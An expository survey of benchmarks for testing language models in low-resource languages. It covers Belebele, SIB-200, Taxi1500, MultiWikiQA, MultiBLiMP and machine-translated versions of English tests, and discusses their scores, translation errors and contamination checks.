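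These methods don't help when every model is guessing. Ji and colleagues ran 32 models on the Quechua part of XCOPA, where guessing would score 50%, and got scores from 48.8% to 54.0%. If 32 people each tossed a coin 500 times, the luckiest would typically get heads 54% or 55% of the time, so the best score is no evidence that any of the models understood the questions. The test separates the models in larger languages. Gemma 2 averaged 73.4% in the high-resource group and scored 50.4% in Quechua.

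The margin of error also covers only the choice of questions. Biderman and colleagues' figures for Mistral-7B differ by 22 points between two answer formats, nearly seven times the margin of a 900-item test. Researchers can check how much such choices matter in a tail language by running the same items with answer letters and with full answers, each with a prompt in English and in the tail language. This quadruples the computing but adds only one short prompt to translate.

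## Tests built from text that already exists in many languages

FLORES-200, the Bible and Wikipedia already exist in hundreds or thousands of languages. To test something other than translation, a researcher can take one of these texts and add only what is missing, such as a question, a topic label or a deliberate mistake. The number of languages the new test covers depends largely on whether someone has to repeat that work in each language.

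| Test | Existing text | What the team added | Languages or varieties | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | FLORES-200 passages | English questions, then human translations of them | 122 | 900 |
| SIB-200 | FLORES-200 sentences | Topic labels on the English sentences | 205 | 204 |
| Taxi1500 | Bible verses | Topic labels on the English verses | 1,504 | 111 |
| MultiWikiQA | Wikipedia articles | Questions from a language model | 306 | Up to 5,000 |
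| MultiBLiMP | Sentences with grammatical annotation | A wrong verb form in each sentence | 101 | About 1,270 on average |

### Reading questions on FLORES passages

Belebele tests reading comprehension. Bandarkar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, hired a language-services company to write one or two English questions, each with four possible answers, on each of 488 passages from FLORES-200. One passage says that most insects can fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide from predators. The question is what this ability increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so matching words in the options to words in the passage doesn't lead to the answer. The team deliberately avoided questions that need outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

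The company and the team went through five rounds of writing and feedback. In each round, the team read a sample of the questions and ran programs over all of them to find any that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example without reading the passage. In the last round, these programs removed about 20% of the questions. The team also trained a simple classifier that uses only which words occur in an item, not their order. It got 28% of the final 900 questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. It got 44% on MCTest, an older English reading test.

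Translators then translated the questions and options while consulting the existing translation of each passage, and a second person proofread the result. Questions average 13 words and options 4, or about 27,000 words per language. The passages would have added another 39,000. Reusing FLORES-200 therefore avoided almost 60% of the translation work, but the questions and options still had to be translated for every new language, which is probably why Belebele covers 122 varieties and not 200.

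Belebele also inherits errors from its FLORES-200 passages. Its translators found these errors especially in lower-resource languages. The team could not correct the passages, so it adjusted the questions case by case, and some mismatches may have survived. The paper on Belebele prints the insect passage with its two questions in four languages. The second Khmer question is about the damage that the former Australian government thought ratifying Kyoto would cause, but its answer options are about insects. This error may be only in the paper's illustration. If it is also in the dataset, models can answer that item only by luck, and people who don't read Khmer would not notice the problem.

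Every part of a Belebele item is in the target language, so a tester can leave English out of the prompt. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) does this by showing the model three solved items first and separating the parts with only line breaks. For the 83 FLORES-200 varieties without Belebele questions, Bandarkar and colleagues suggest giving the model the passage in the tail language and the question in English. This would require no new translation, but it wouldn't show whether the model understands a question in that language.

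In the table below, the 2023 scores are Bandarkar and colleagues' own, and the 2025 scores come from Ji and colleagues. The 2026 scores come from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), an assessment of a model by the company TypeSafe AI.

| Model | Year | English | All 122 varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoXLM, encoder-only | 2023 | 79.3% | 56.2% (average) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 87.7% | 51.1% (average) |
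| Llama 2 70B, base | 2023 | 90.9% | 48.0% (average) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 2025 | 74.6% | 40.7% (average) |
| Jev | 2026 | 97.2% | 91.1% (median) |

In 2023 an encoder with about 550 million parameters did better across the 122 varieties than much larger decoder-only models, because its developers had trained it on a balanced mix of about 100 languages. The decoders' main difficulty was reading the language. Machine-translating the passages, questions and options into English raised the average score of Llama 2's chat version in 91 languages from 44% to 57%.

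Jev scores at least 90% in 71 varieties and below 70% in ten, with a low of 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. Four members of Bandarkar's team, who each answered about 30 English questions, averaged 97.6%, so Jev has almost no room to improve in English. The test can no longer separate the strongest models in large languages, where a few faulty questions could affect scores as much as any real difference between the models. In the weakest languages, scores still have plenty of room to rise.

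### Topic labels copied from English

A sentence about football is still about football after translation, so anyone who labels the English version of a parallel text by topic can use the same labels for every translation without being able to read the other languages.

For *SIB-200*, four native English speakers from the paper's own team sorted 2,009 FLORES-200 sentences into 14 topics and a category for everything else. Each sentence took up to a minute, so one person would need up to about 33 hours to label the set. The four annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a sentence about the heart pumping blood, two chose science and two chose health. The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts. The team then dropped the small topics and "nature", which overlapped with science and geography, and merged science with technology.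 That left 1,004 sentences in seven topics, 204 of them for testing.

A quarter of the test sentences are about science or technology, so a program that always gives that answer scores 25%. This is a better baseline than the 14% from random guessing.

Early scores varied widely. XLM-R, an encoder-only model, scored 92% in English and averaged 76% across languages when the team fine-tuned it separately in each one. GPT-4, with an English prompt and no examples, scored 77% in English and averaged 49% across languages. It scored 29% in the Atlantic-Congo languages and 10% in the five Nilotic languages, which are spoken in East Africa. The team also trained a small network from scratch, using only the words and short word sequences in each sentence as input. With about 700 labelled training sentences per language, this network averaged 63% overall and 59% in the Nilotic languages. A score of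 around 60% is therefore possible from keywords alone, at least with training examples. Jev's scores in 2026 ranged from about 92% in the best languages to 19.6% in Santali written in the Ol Chiki script, which is lower than a program that always answered "science" would score.

In *Taxi1500*, Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023) did the same with Bible verses, using only the New Testament because many languages have no translation of the Old. Their first lists of topics, which included "Eschatology" and "Philosophy", confused crowdworkers, and the team went through seven versions before settling on recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence. Three annotators picked out 1,077 verses with a reasonably clear topic, and workers in the US labelled each verse ten times. Each verse was given its most common label, with ties broken at random.

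Agreement among the workers was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Keeping only the verses on which at least nine of the ten workers agreed would have raised it to 0.83 but left only 233 verses. Ma and colleagues kept all 1,077, so a model that understands a verse perfectly may still give it a different label.

Taxi1500 covers 1,504 languages from 113 families, but copyright limits what others can use. The public release contained 670 languages in 1,430 editions, so anyone without separate access to the other translations can run the test in fewer than half of its languages.

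Ma and colleagues tested how well encoders classify verses by topic, using macro-F1. F1 combines the share of verses a model assigns to a topic that belong there with the share of the topic's verses that it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the topics. In ten tail languages, including Cherokee and Komi-Zyrian, the base version of XLM-R averaged 0.14 after fine-tuning on English verses and 0.45 after fine-tuning on 860 verses in the language itself. In ten larger languages, it averaged 0.45 and 0.54.

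The choice of text can reverse a comparison between models. Glot500, an encoder that extends XLM-R to about 500 languages, did far better than XLM-R on Taxi1500 in the languages that only Glot500 was trained on. On SIB-200, XLM-R usually beat Glot500 even in languages missing from XLM-R's training data, as long as that data included their script, and Glot500 came first in only 3 of 205 languages. The SIB-200 team suggests that this is because Glot500 was trained largely on religious text. If so, a high score on Taxi1500 may only reflect training on a lot of Bible text.

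Decoder-only models do very badly on the verse-classification test. Ji and colleagues tested 32 of them, with 7 to 10 billion parameters, and their average scores ranged from 7% to 25%. All 32 averages are within the range that a program could score by giving the same answer to every verse, which is 5% if the answer is always "violence" and 26% if it is always "recommendation". The 32 models included two versions of the model that Lin and colleagues had reported at 49% on the same test, and these scored 25% and 23%. Lin and colleagues had used fewer languages and their own prompt, which may account for the gap. The test currently gives very little information for ranking decoder-only models in 1,500 languages.

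### Questions written by a language model

Smart (2025) built the reading test *MultiWikiQA* without human writers or translators. Smart gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a Wikipedia article in, for example, Bashkir, and told it to write two to ten questions in Bashkir and copy a short answer to each exactly from the article. A program discarded any answer that did not appear word for word in the article. Gemini then reworded each question without seeing the article, so that a model taking the test could not find the answer just by matching words. This rewording can change a question's meaning, and no later step checked whether the original answer was still correct.

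Smart stopped at 5,000 items per language, or earlier if the articles ran out, which happened in 101 languages. Cree has 33 items and Cheyenne has 25. The total is 1,220,757 items in 306 languages, counting Mandarin and Portuguese twice each and including Volapük, Lojban and Old English.

To check the questions, Smart asked speakers on social media to each rate 50 random questions from one star (not natural at all) to three (natural). The 156 people who answered covered 30 languages, about five people per language, and every language averaged more than two stars (mostly natural). Six of the languages, including Bashkir, Udmurt and Faroese, have fewer than a million native speakers, so the ratings are good evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could write passable questions in some small languages.

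Smart is "quite confident" that the result extends to the other 276 languages, because the 30 come from many families and resource levels. But the 30 are not a random sample. Smart added a survey when a speaker who had found the site asked for one, so these languages have speakers who are active online and interested in language technology. Gemini probably saw more text in them than in many of the rest. People were also told to ignore whether a question was answerable, so the survey did not measure wrong answers or questions that don't fit the article, even in the 30 languages.

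Smart tested six models in the 261 languages with enough items. It scored their answers by F1, which measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.1, a decoder-only model with 24 billion parameters, averaged 56%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52%. XLM-R averaged 20% after training on the test's training items.

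| Language | Mistral Small 3.1, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 90.6% | 89.2% | 49.4% |
| English | 78.5% | 71.4% | 28.1% |
| Igbo | 53.3% | 60.7% | 2.5% |
| Khmer | 7.4% | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| Tibetan | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

All three models score higher in Welsh than in English, but they probably don't read Welsh better. Each language has its own articles, so the Welsh questions are probably easier, and scores in different languages are not comparable. In Khmer, XLM-R scores almost as high as in English, so many of the Khmer questions must be usable, and Mistral's 7% reflects a weakness of Mistral. There is no such evidence for Tibetan, because every model fails. The models may not know Tibetan, Gemini may have written bad questions, or the scoring may be at fault, since Tibetan has no spaces between words and the usual way of counting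 shared words relies on them. A few Tibetan readers could settle this by answering 50 of the questions.

### Correct and incorrect sentences

MultiBLiMP, a grammar test, needs no translation because it draws on two databases that linguists built over many years. Universal Dependencies contains sentences in 168 languages, with notes marking the subject, the verb, and so on. UniMorph lists the forms of words, such as "walk" and "walks", in 183 languages.

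*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that finds a sentence with a subject and a verb, looks up another form of the verb and swaps it in. For example, "The boys walk" becomes "The boys walks". A model passes the item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one.

The difficulty is that the changed sentence is not wrong in every language. Turkish speakers may use either a singular or a plural verb after a plural subject, and they use the singular more often. So the program first estimates, from the annotated sentences, how often the verb matches the subject:

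$$P(\text{plural verb} \mid \text{plural subject}, \text{word order})$$

When the subject comes before the verb, this figure is 0.989 in Dutch and 0.161 in Turkish. A statistical test then checks whether the true figure is above or below 0.9. The program drops the pattern if the figure is clearly below 0.9, and keeps it if the figure is clearly above or there are too few sentences to tell.

The procedure produced 1.4 million pairs. Jumelet and colleagues kept at most 100 for each grammatical pattern, which left 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. In 14 of these languages, no pattern clearly passed the test, so some of their "wrong" sentences may be acceptable. The team checked samples in some languages but found a full human check too expensive. This uncertainty is most likely in languages with few annotated sentences, which tend to be tail languages.

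The team tested 42 models. The table shows the best two, plus Chang and colleagues' small single-language Goldfish models. It groups languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Bottom 60% of languages | Middle 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Goldfish, 125 million parameters | 88.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% |

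Goldfish models exist for only 70 of the languages, so their 88% isn't strictly comparable. But in 14 languages they were significantly better than every multilingual model, while Llama 3 70B came out ahead in two and Gemma 3 in three. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that speakers of some neglected languages may gain more from regional projects than from being included in a huge multilingual model. A grammar test isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a Goldfish model can't answer questions even when it picks the right verb form.

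Models also made errors more often when the correct verb form took more tokens than the wrong one. A model can therefore lose points for how its tokeniser splits words as well as for weak grammar.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple", since Goldfish models average 95.8% across European languages. It is still hard in tail languages, where the base models in Chen and Jumelet's comparison scored low. A larger limitation is that the test only works in languages whose verbs change with the subject. Indonesian verbs don't, and *Copy First, Translate Later* found no comparable grammar test for Indonesian, although it is one of the world's largest languages. This requirement and the mix of languages in Universal Dependencies also tilt the test towards Indo-European languages.

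### Running many tests with one tool

Each of these tests has its own file format, prompts and language codes. Mandarin may appear as "zh", "zho", "cmn" or "Chinese", and someone who wants every available test in Kinyarwanda has to search them one at a time. *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that converts the codes to one standard and detects the script from up to 100 lines of each dataset. A user can name a language, or a group such as the Bantu languages, and the tool finds all matching test sets, runs the model and calculates the scores.

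GlotEval also stores prompts by language. A tester can write one prompt and have Microsoft's translation service translate it into more than 130 languages. For any other language the tool defaults to English, so models are still prompted in English for most tail languages.

GlotEval combines 22 benchmarks and covers more than 1,500 languages. Half of the benchmarks are translation sets, and the large total depends on Taxi1500, since no other set covers more than about 550 languages. GlotEval lists two sets under comprehension, Global MMLU and a similar set in 14 languages, but both test school and university knowledge. Belebele isn't in the list. For open-ended writing, GlotEval uses self-BLEU, which measures how similar a model's texts are to one another, so a model that writes varied nonsense would score well.

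The paper demonstrates the tool only on translation. Luo and colleagues compared Llama 2 with EMMA-500, a version of Llama 2 trained further on hundreds of languages, across six sets of translation directions and with prompts in several languages. EMMA-500 scored higher in most cases, especially with prompts that weren't in English. The experiment shows that the tool can systematically vary the prompt language and the translation direction, but adds no evidence about other abilities in tail languages. A tool like this also can't supply tests of those abilities where none exist.

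### Simple tasks, narrow subjects and shared passages

Without these tests, most of the languages they cover would have scores only on translation. But in every test, the model only has to pick a label, an option, a sentence or a few words from a text.

Reading a short passage is easier than many things people want from a chatbot. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which presents a Polish model, compares three models with 11 to 15 billion parameters. They averaged 82% to 86% on Belebele, which tests reading of short passages, in 28 European varieties, but only 59% to 65% on INCLUDE, which uses questions from local exams, in 20 European languages. The ranking also changed, with the Chinese model Qwen2.5 ahead on Belebele and Bielik ahead on INCLUDE. So even among well-supported languages, a reading score is a rough guide to what a model knows.

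On a reading test such as Belebele, low scores are more informative than high ones. If a model scores 97% in English and 37% in Nigerian Fulfulde, it is very unlikely to give good medical advice in Fulfulde, unless the Fulfulde test items are badly faulty. A model that scores 90% in another tail language can find facts in a short passage, but may still write the language badly or reason poorly in it.

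These tests also cover a narrow range of subjects. FLORES-200 uses news, children's non-fiction and travel advice, Taxi1500 uses Bible verses, and MultiWikiQA uses Wikipedia articles. Very little of this resembles a message to a relative or a question about a sick goat. Models have probably also seen much of the Bible and Wikipedia in training.

Several of the tests also share their text, so their results are not fully independent. Belebele, SIB-200 and the plain-text comparison of the Goldfish models all reuse sentences from the FLORES-200 translation test. Where the FLORES translation is bad, as Taguchi and colleagues found in Jinghpaw, models could score poorly on all four.

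*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* compares Jev's scores on Belebele and SIB-200 in the 117 varieties that both tests cover. The rank correlation is 0.69, where 1 would mean that both tests put the languages in the same order. The paper concludes that the drop in performance comes from the language and not from the task. That is probably mostly right, but both tests use sentences from FLORES-200, and poor translations of those sentences would produce the same pattern. AfriXNLI, the inference test in IrokoBench, is better evidence because its sentences don't come from FLORES-200. Jev scored 90.5% on it in English, 82.7% in French and between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages, and bad FLORES translations can't explain that gap.

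## Tests translated by machine from English

A machine translation system can produce versions of an English test in 200 languages for little more than the cost of computing.

A machine-translated test reuses the English answer key. An item in XCOPA, the test of cause and effect, has one sentence and two possible causes or effects. For example, an item might ask for the cause of "The bucket was empty" and offer the options "It had a hole" and "It had rained". When a program translates the three sentences into Lao, the first option is still right. Nobody who reads Lao takes part, so the method is cheap and its mistakes are hard to notice.

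Translation can also make the answer key wrong. Many languages have one word for blue and green, so a question with "blue" as the right answer and "green" as a wrong one may end up with two right answers.

Rajaee and colleagues found that NLLB, Meta's translation system, tends to add made-up content when it translates a lone name, date or place. It sometimes leaves a name in Latin letters and sometimes converts it to the local script, so an answer may no longer match the passage it came from. It also skips sentences when it translates a whole paragraph. It works much better for tests made of full sentences, translated one at a time, than for tests with answers of one or two words.

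A program can find some of these faults without help from a speaker of the language. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) audited EU20, five English tests that the translation service DeepL had put into 20 European languages. Of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag, a common-sense test, 327 had an empty answer option in at least one language. HellaSwag's options are often fragments of sentences, which DeepL seems to have trouble translating. The German version was also missing 63 items.

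The team then estimated translation quality with a learned metric that scores a translation from 0 to 1 without a human reference. The median was 0.97 or higher in every language for ARC, a school science test, but between 0.42 and 0.65 for HellaSwag, a common-sense test. German, Danish and Swedish scored about 0.87 across the tests, while Latvian scored 0.75. If a model does worse on common sense than on science in Latvian, part of the difference may come from DeepL's translations. All 20 languages have far more text than a tail language.

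### Human and machine versions of the same test

Rajaee and colleagues ran the widest check of the method. They translated four tests, XNLI, XCOPA, PAWS-X and XStoryCloze, into 198 languages with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. In PAWS-X, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same, and in XStoryCloze it picks the more likely of two endings to a short story. Each test already had human translations in 6 to 14 languages, so the team could compare a model's scores on the human and machine translations in those languages.

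The team tested three models. It fine-tuned XLM-R, an encoder-only model, on the English version of each task. It gave English instructions without solved examples to BLOOMz, a decoder-only model with 7.1 billion parameters, and Aya, an encoder-decoder model with 13 billion. BLOOMz and Aya failed to use "neutral", one of XNLI's three answers, so the team merged it with "contradiction". The team did not test either model on PAWS-X because their developers had used it in instruction training.

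The gaps in the table are the average and largest absolute differences between scores on the two versions, calculated from the published whole-number scores. The rank correlation measures how similarly a model's languages rank on the two versions.

| Model | Test | Languages compared | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | XCOPA | 11 | 4.8 | 10 (Quechua) | 0.78 |
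| XLM-R | XNLI | 14 | 2.6 | 7 (Urdu) | 0.82 |
| XLM-R | PAWS-X | 6 | 1.3 | 3 (Japanese) | 0.83 |
| XLM-R | XStoryCloze | 10 | 0.7 | 1 (seven languages) | 0.99 |
| BLOOMz | XCOPA | 9 | 1.9 | 4 (Chinese) | 0.89 |
| BLOOMz | XNLI, two answers | 13 | 1.4 | 2 (five languages) | 0.95 |
| BLOOMz | XStoryCloze | 10 | 1.1 | 6 (Basque) | 0.97 |
| Aya | XCOPA | 11 | 1.5 | 4 (Swahili) | 0.82 |
| Aya | XNLI, two answers | 14 | 0.4 | 1 (six languages) | 0.93 |
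| Aya | XStoryCloze | 10 | 4.7 | 8 (Basque, Burmese, Russian) | 0.77 |

The gaps are small, averaging about 2 points, and the rank correlations average 0.87. The paper's introduction gives more favourable figures, with a gap below 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.95, while its body puts the gap at about 2.6. On any of these figures, a machine-translated test gives a fair idea of which languages a model handles well or badly. The rank correlation doesn't show whether two models would come out in the same order in a given language, which matters more to someone choosing a model for that language.

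The largest gap is in Quechua, the clearest tail language in the comparison. XLM-R scored 49% on the human version of XCOPA, about the same as guessing, and 59% on the machine version. In Haitian Creole it scored 50% on the human version and 57% on the machine version. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that translationese may explain such gains. A machine translation follows the English wording closely, which may make it easier for a model that learned the task in English. If so, the machine version would hide the model's failure on normal Quechua. BLOOMz and Aya scored about the same on both Quechua versions, so the gap does not appear in every model.

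The team also checked whether models were more accurate in the languages that NLLB translates well, as measured by chrF++. The correlations were mostly weak, and the team concluded that small differences in translation quality hardly matter. The comparison with human translations suggests that they do. Some correlation is likely even on the human versions, because NLLB and the models tend to be good at the same languages. But the correlation was higher on the machine version in all ten combinations of model and test, as one would expect if poor translations lower the scores. For XLM-R on XNLI, it was 0.66 on the machine version and 0.11 on the human version. However, each figure comes from 14 languages at most.

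### Filtering with an LLM judge

Where no human translation exists, a team could ask a language model to find the bad machine translations and drop them. Rajaee and colleagues had Gemma 3 list the errors in each translation and label each one major or minor. In XCOPA it found an average of 0.67 major errors per item in Italian and 2.30 in Quechua. Items that Aya got right in the human translation and wrong in the machine translation usually had slightly more major errors than the rest.

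The team then removed every item with more than two major errors and measured Aya's gap again. They report that the gap shrank in most cases, but their table shows this in only 12 of 35 combinations of test and language. The gap stayed the same in 19 combinations, 12 of which had no gap to begin with, and it widened in the other 4. On the Basque stories it grew from 8 points to 17.

The judge also marks correct translations as wrong. In one published example, NLLB translated "I am certain as to the reason why" into Spanish as "Estoy seguro de la razón", which is correct, but Gemma 3 counted the missing "as to" as a major error. A judge that makes this mistake in Spanish is unlikely to be reliable in Quechua. Even with a perfect judge, the filter would remove much of the Quechua test, which has 2.3 major errors per item.

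### Low-resource languages that flatter the models

Rajaee and colleagues used the translated tests to check whether the few low-resource languages in existing benchmarks represent the others. They counted a language as low-resource for a model if it made up some, but less than 0.1%, of the model's training data. That gave 30 languages for XLM-R, 21 for BLOOMz and 57 for Aya. For each model, they compared the average score on the low-resource languages in the original benchmark with the average on the whole group. All the scores in the table come from machine-translated versions.

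| Model | Test | Low-resource languages in the original test | All low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | XNLI | 74.4% | 71.9% | 2.5 |
| XLM-R | XCOPA | 66.4% | 61.7% | 4.7 |
| XLM-R | XStoryCloze | 74.1% | 69.9% | 4.2 |
| BLOOMz | XNLI, two answers | 70.9% | 68.3% | 2.6 |
| BLOOMz | XCOPA | 63.0% | 54.3% | 8.7 |
| BLOOMz | XStoryCloze | 79.4% | 64.5% | 14.9 |
| Aya | XNLI, two answers | 73.5% | 75.5% | −2.0 |
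| Aya | XCOPA | 82.8% | 79.8% | 3.0 |
| Aya | XStoryCloze | 85.5% | 86.4% | −0.9 |

Guessing would score 50% on XCOPA. A score of 63.0% suggests that BLOOMz has some grasp of cause and effect in its weaker languages, while 54.3% is barely better than chance. Anyone who relied on the original benchmark would therefore overestimate the model. The gap is probably because benchmark makers choose low-resource languages for which they can find professional translators, such as Swahili, and these languages also tend to have more text.

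The paper's introduction puts the largest overestimate at up to 4 points, but its body gives 4.7 and 8.7, both for XCOPA. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, the 2024 version of the study, gave 7%. None of these figures matches the largest difference in the table, which is 14.9 points for BLOOMz on XStoryCloze. The bias is reversed for Aya on two of its three tests, so both its size and its direction depend on the model.

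Some of the difference may also come from the quality of NLLB's translations. On FLORES-200, NLLB's chrF++ score averages 52.5 in the languages that are high-resource in XLM-R's training data, 46.1 in the low-resource ones and 40.3 in those missing from that data. If translations are worse in the languages outside the original benchmarks, models will score lower in those languages even if they are equally capable in them.

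When a model has never seen a language, as is the case for most of the tail, it is impossible to tell whether a low score comes from the model or the translation. XLM-R had no Jinghpaw in its training data. On the machine-translated XNLI it scored 39% in Jinghpaw, where guessing would give 33%, and 87% in English. Perhaps XLM-R can't read Jinghpaw, or perhaps NLLB's Jinghpaw makes no sense. XLM-R scored 72% in Jinghpaw on PAWS-X, but a model may be able to spot differences between two sentences without understanding either. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* supports this doubt, reporting that a much simpler network, trained on the English version of each task and given word vectors for the other languages, did about as well as the large models in unseen languages.

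### Languages that translation systems don't cover

Human and machine translations can be compared only where human translations exist. Rajaee and colleagues had human translations in 25 languages besides English, most of them large. For more than 170 other languages they had only machine translations, and the good agreement in German or Thai is weak evidence about those languages. Translation systems are also much worse at writing tail languages than at reading them, and translating a test from English requires writing.

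Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), in *LAG-MMLU*, tried the method on Latvian and on Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers in Kenya and very little digital text. They drew 112 four-choice questions at random from MMLU, an English test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For Latvian, they used a free translation service, and a fluent speaker corrected the output. For Giriama, translation systems kept mistaking the language for Swahili, so the team gave up on machine translation and had a native speaker with long experience as a translator write that version.

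| Model | English | Latvian, corrected | Latvian, machine only | Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.5% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 78.6% | 73.2% | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 80.4% | 77.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 75.9% | 72.3% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.9% | 68.8% | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 34.8% |
| Average | 83.6% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 47.6% |

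The Latvian results agree with those of Rajaee and colleagues. Correcting the translations raised the average by only 3 points, which is not statistically significant. Giriama had no machine version to compare, and scores on the human version were 36 points lower than in English, a drop that a purely automatic project would have missed.

The study has only 112 questions, so each score has a margin of about 9 points, and one person translated the Giriama questions. It also shows a gap in coverage rather than bad output from a system that supports the language, and NLLB doesn't support Giriama either. A team can see when a system doesn't support a language. But a system that lists a tail language always returns some text, and a team that can't read it may publish it as a test.

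Newer systems cover more languages, and Etori and colleagues noticed that some of the models they tested translated much better than the free service. They hesitated to use those models for translation because a model may do better on its own translations than on another model's.

Even a well-translated question can be a poor one. One of the 112 questions is what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to a nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", but the rhyme is English, so a Giriama speaker has no particular reason to know it.

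### Versions that people have partly checked

Some teams start with machine translation and add human translations or corrections where they can. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) put all 14,000 or so questions in MMLU's test set through Google Translate. Their final set covers 42 languages: English, 14 with professional translations or corrections, 11 with corrections by community volunteers, and 16 with Google Translate alone. They chose Google Translate partly because language models tend to favour text they generated themselves.

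Professionals changed 38.5% of the translations they checked, and volunteers changed 17.7%. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to time and resources rather than to better translations in the volunteers' languages. If that is right, many awkward or wrong sentences remain in those languages, and a score gap between two of the 42 languages may reflect how much checking each received.

The project also labelled questions that depend on a particular culture, region or dialect. Annotators read 2,850 of the English questions and judged that 28% were of this kind, mostly because they required knowledge of the United States or Europe. The labels let a tester report scores on these questions separately, but Global MMLU adds no questions about other parts of the world. According to the paper, using only the culture-bound questions moved models by an average of 7.3 places in a ranking of 14.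 That figure is probably the sum of all the models' moves in a language, because even a complete reversal of the ranking would move each model by only 7 places on average.

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translated 11,829 questions from a harder English test, with ten answer options per question, into 28 languages. It used the same method for every language so that differences in method would not distort comparisons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, then reviewed and improved its translation, and an OpenAI model checked for serious discrepancies.

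In 15 of the languages, two professional translators each rated the translations of 280 questions, about 2% of the test, on a scale of 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.70 in Chinese, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Only the Yoruba law questions scored low enough for the team to translate them again. The project cost nearly $80,000, including the computing to test models. Human translation into 28 languages would have cost about $2 million, at 10 cents a word and 60 words per question.

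The ratings make low scores in Wolof easier to interpret, because a model that knows the language could probably understand the translations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.5% in English and 58.6% in Wolof. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.7% in English and only 24.1% in Wolof, so the test can separate two strong models in a tail language. InternLM3, a small Chinese model, scored 0.6% in Wolof and 0.0% in Czech, below the 10% that guessing would give. It probably failed to produce answers in the form that the scoring program expected.

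*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor*, from German government and research bodies, covers more languages at the expense of checking the translations. It uses human translations of MMLU, ARC, the maths test GSM8K and TruthfulQA where they exist. Where they don't, it uses Google Translate for the 100 most spoken languages, including 61 for MMLU and 94 for ARC. Languages outside the top 100 are usually tested only on translation and topic classification.

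When the monitor launched in 2025, it used only ten items for each combination of model, task and language. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 31 percentage points, so a model's score on one task in one language is uninformative, though the average over 100 languages is still useful. The team planned to add more items.

### Leaks from the English original

A newly translated test can already be contaminated if the model has seen the English original. A model that has seen an English maths problem with its solution may recognise the Yoruba translation from the numbers and names alone and repeat the memorised answer. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* cites work by Yao and colleagues in which contamination with the English version of a test inflated scores on translations.

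The same audit summarizes earlier checks for overlapping text and other signs that a model had been trained on a test. The checks flagged 9 of 10 models on PAWS-X and XCOPA, and 7 of 10 on XNLI and XStoryCloze. Rajaee and colleagues translated these same four tests. The checks didn't include their three models, but this kind of exposure could distort a comparison like theirs, because a model trained on the human translations would do worse on a new machine translation, even a good one.

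*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a Microsoft paper, reports two newer checks on seven models. For the first, called STAMP, the language model Qwen-3.5 wrote nine paraphrases of each test item. A model that has learned only the subject should do about as well on the paraphrases as on the original. If it does significantly better on the original wording, it has probably seen that wording in training. The paper tests each combination of model and language for this gap and reports the share where it is statistically significant.

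The second, the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ), is multiple-choice. GPT-4.1 makes four altered copies of an item by replacing words with synonyms. The quiz first shows the model being tested only these copies and the option "none of these", to find out which positions it rarely picks. It then puts the original in one of those positions. A model that has never seen the item should pick the original about 20% of the time, since there are five options.

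| Test | Content | STAMP: combinations flagged | DCQ: original recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Paraphrases | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | School maths | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | School maths in African languages | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | Knowledge, low-resource Indian languages | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | MMLU, professionally translated | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | MMLU in 42 languages | 1.7% | 17.5% |
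| FLORES | Translation | 1.2% | Not tested |
| INCLUDE | Local exams | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | Knowledge, written for India | 0.0% | 21.7% |

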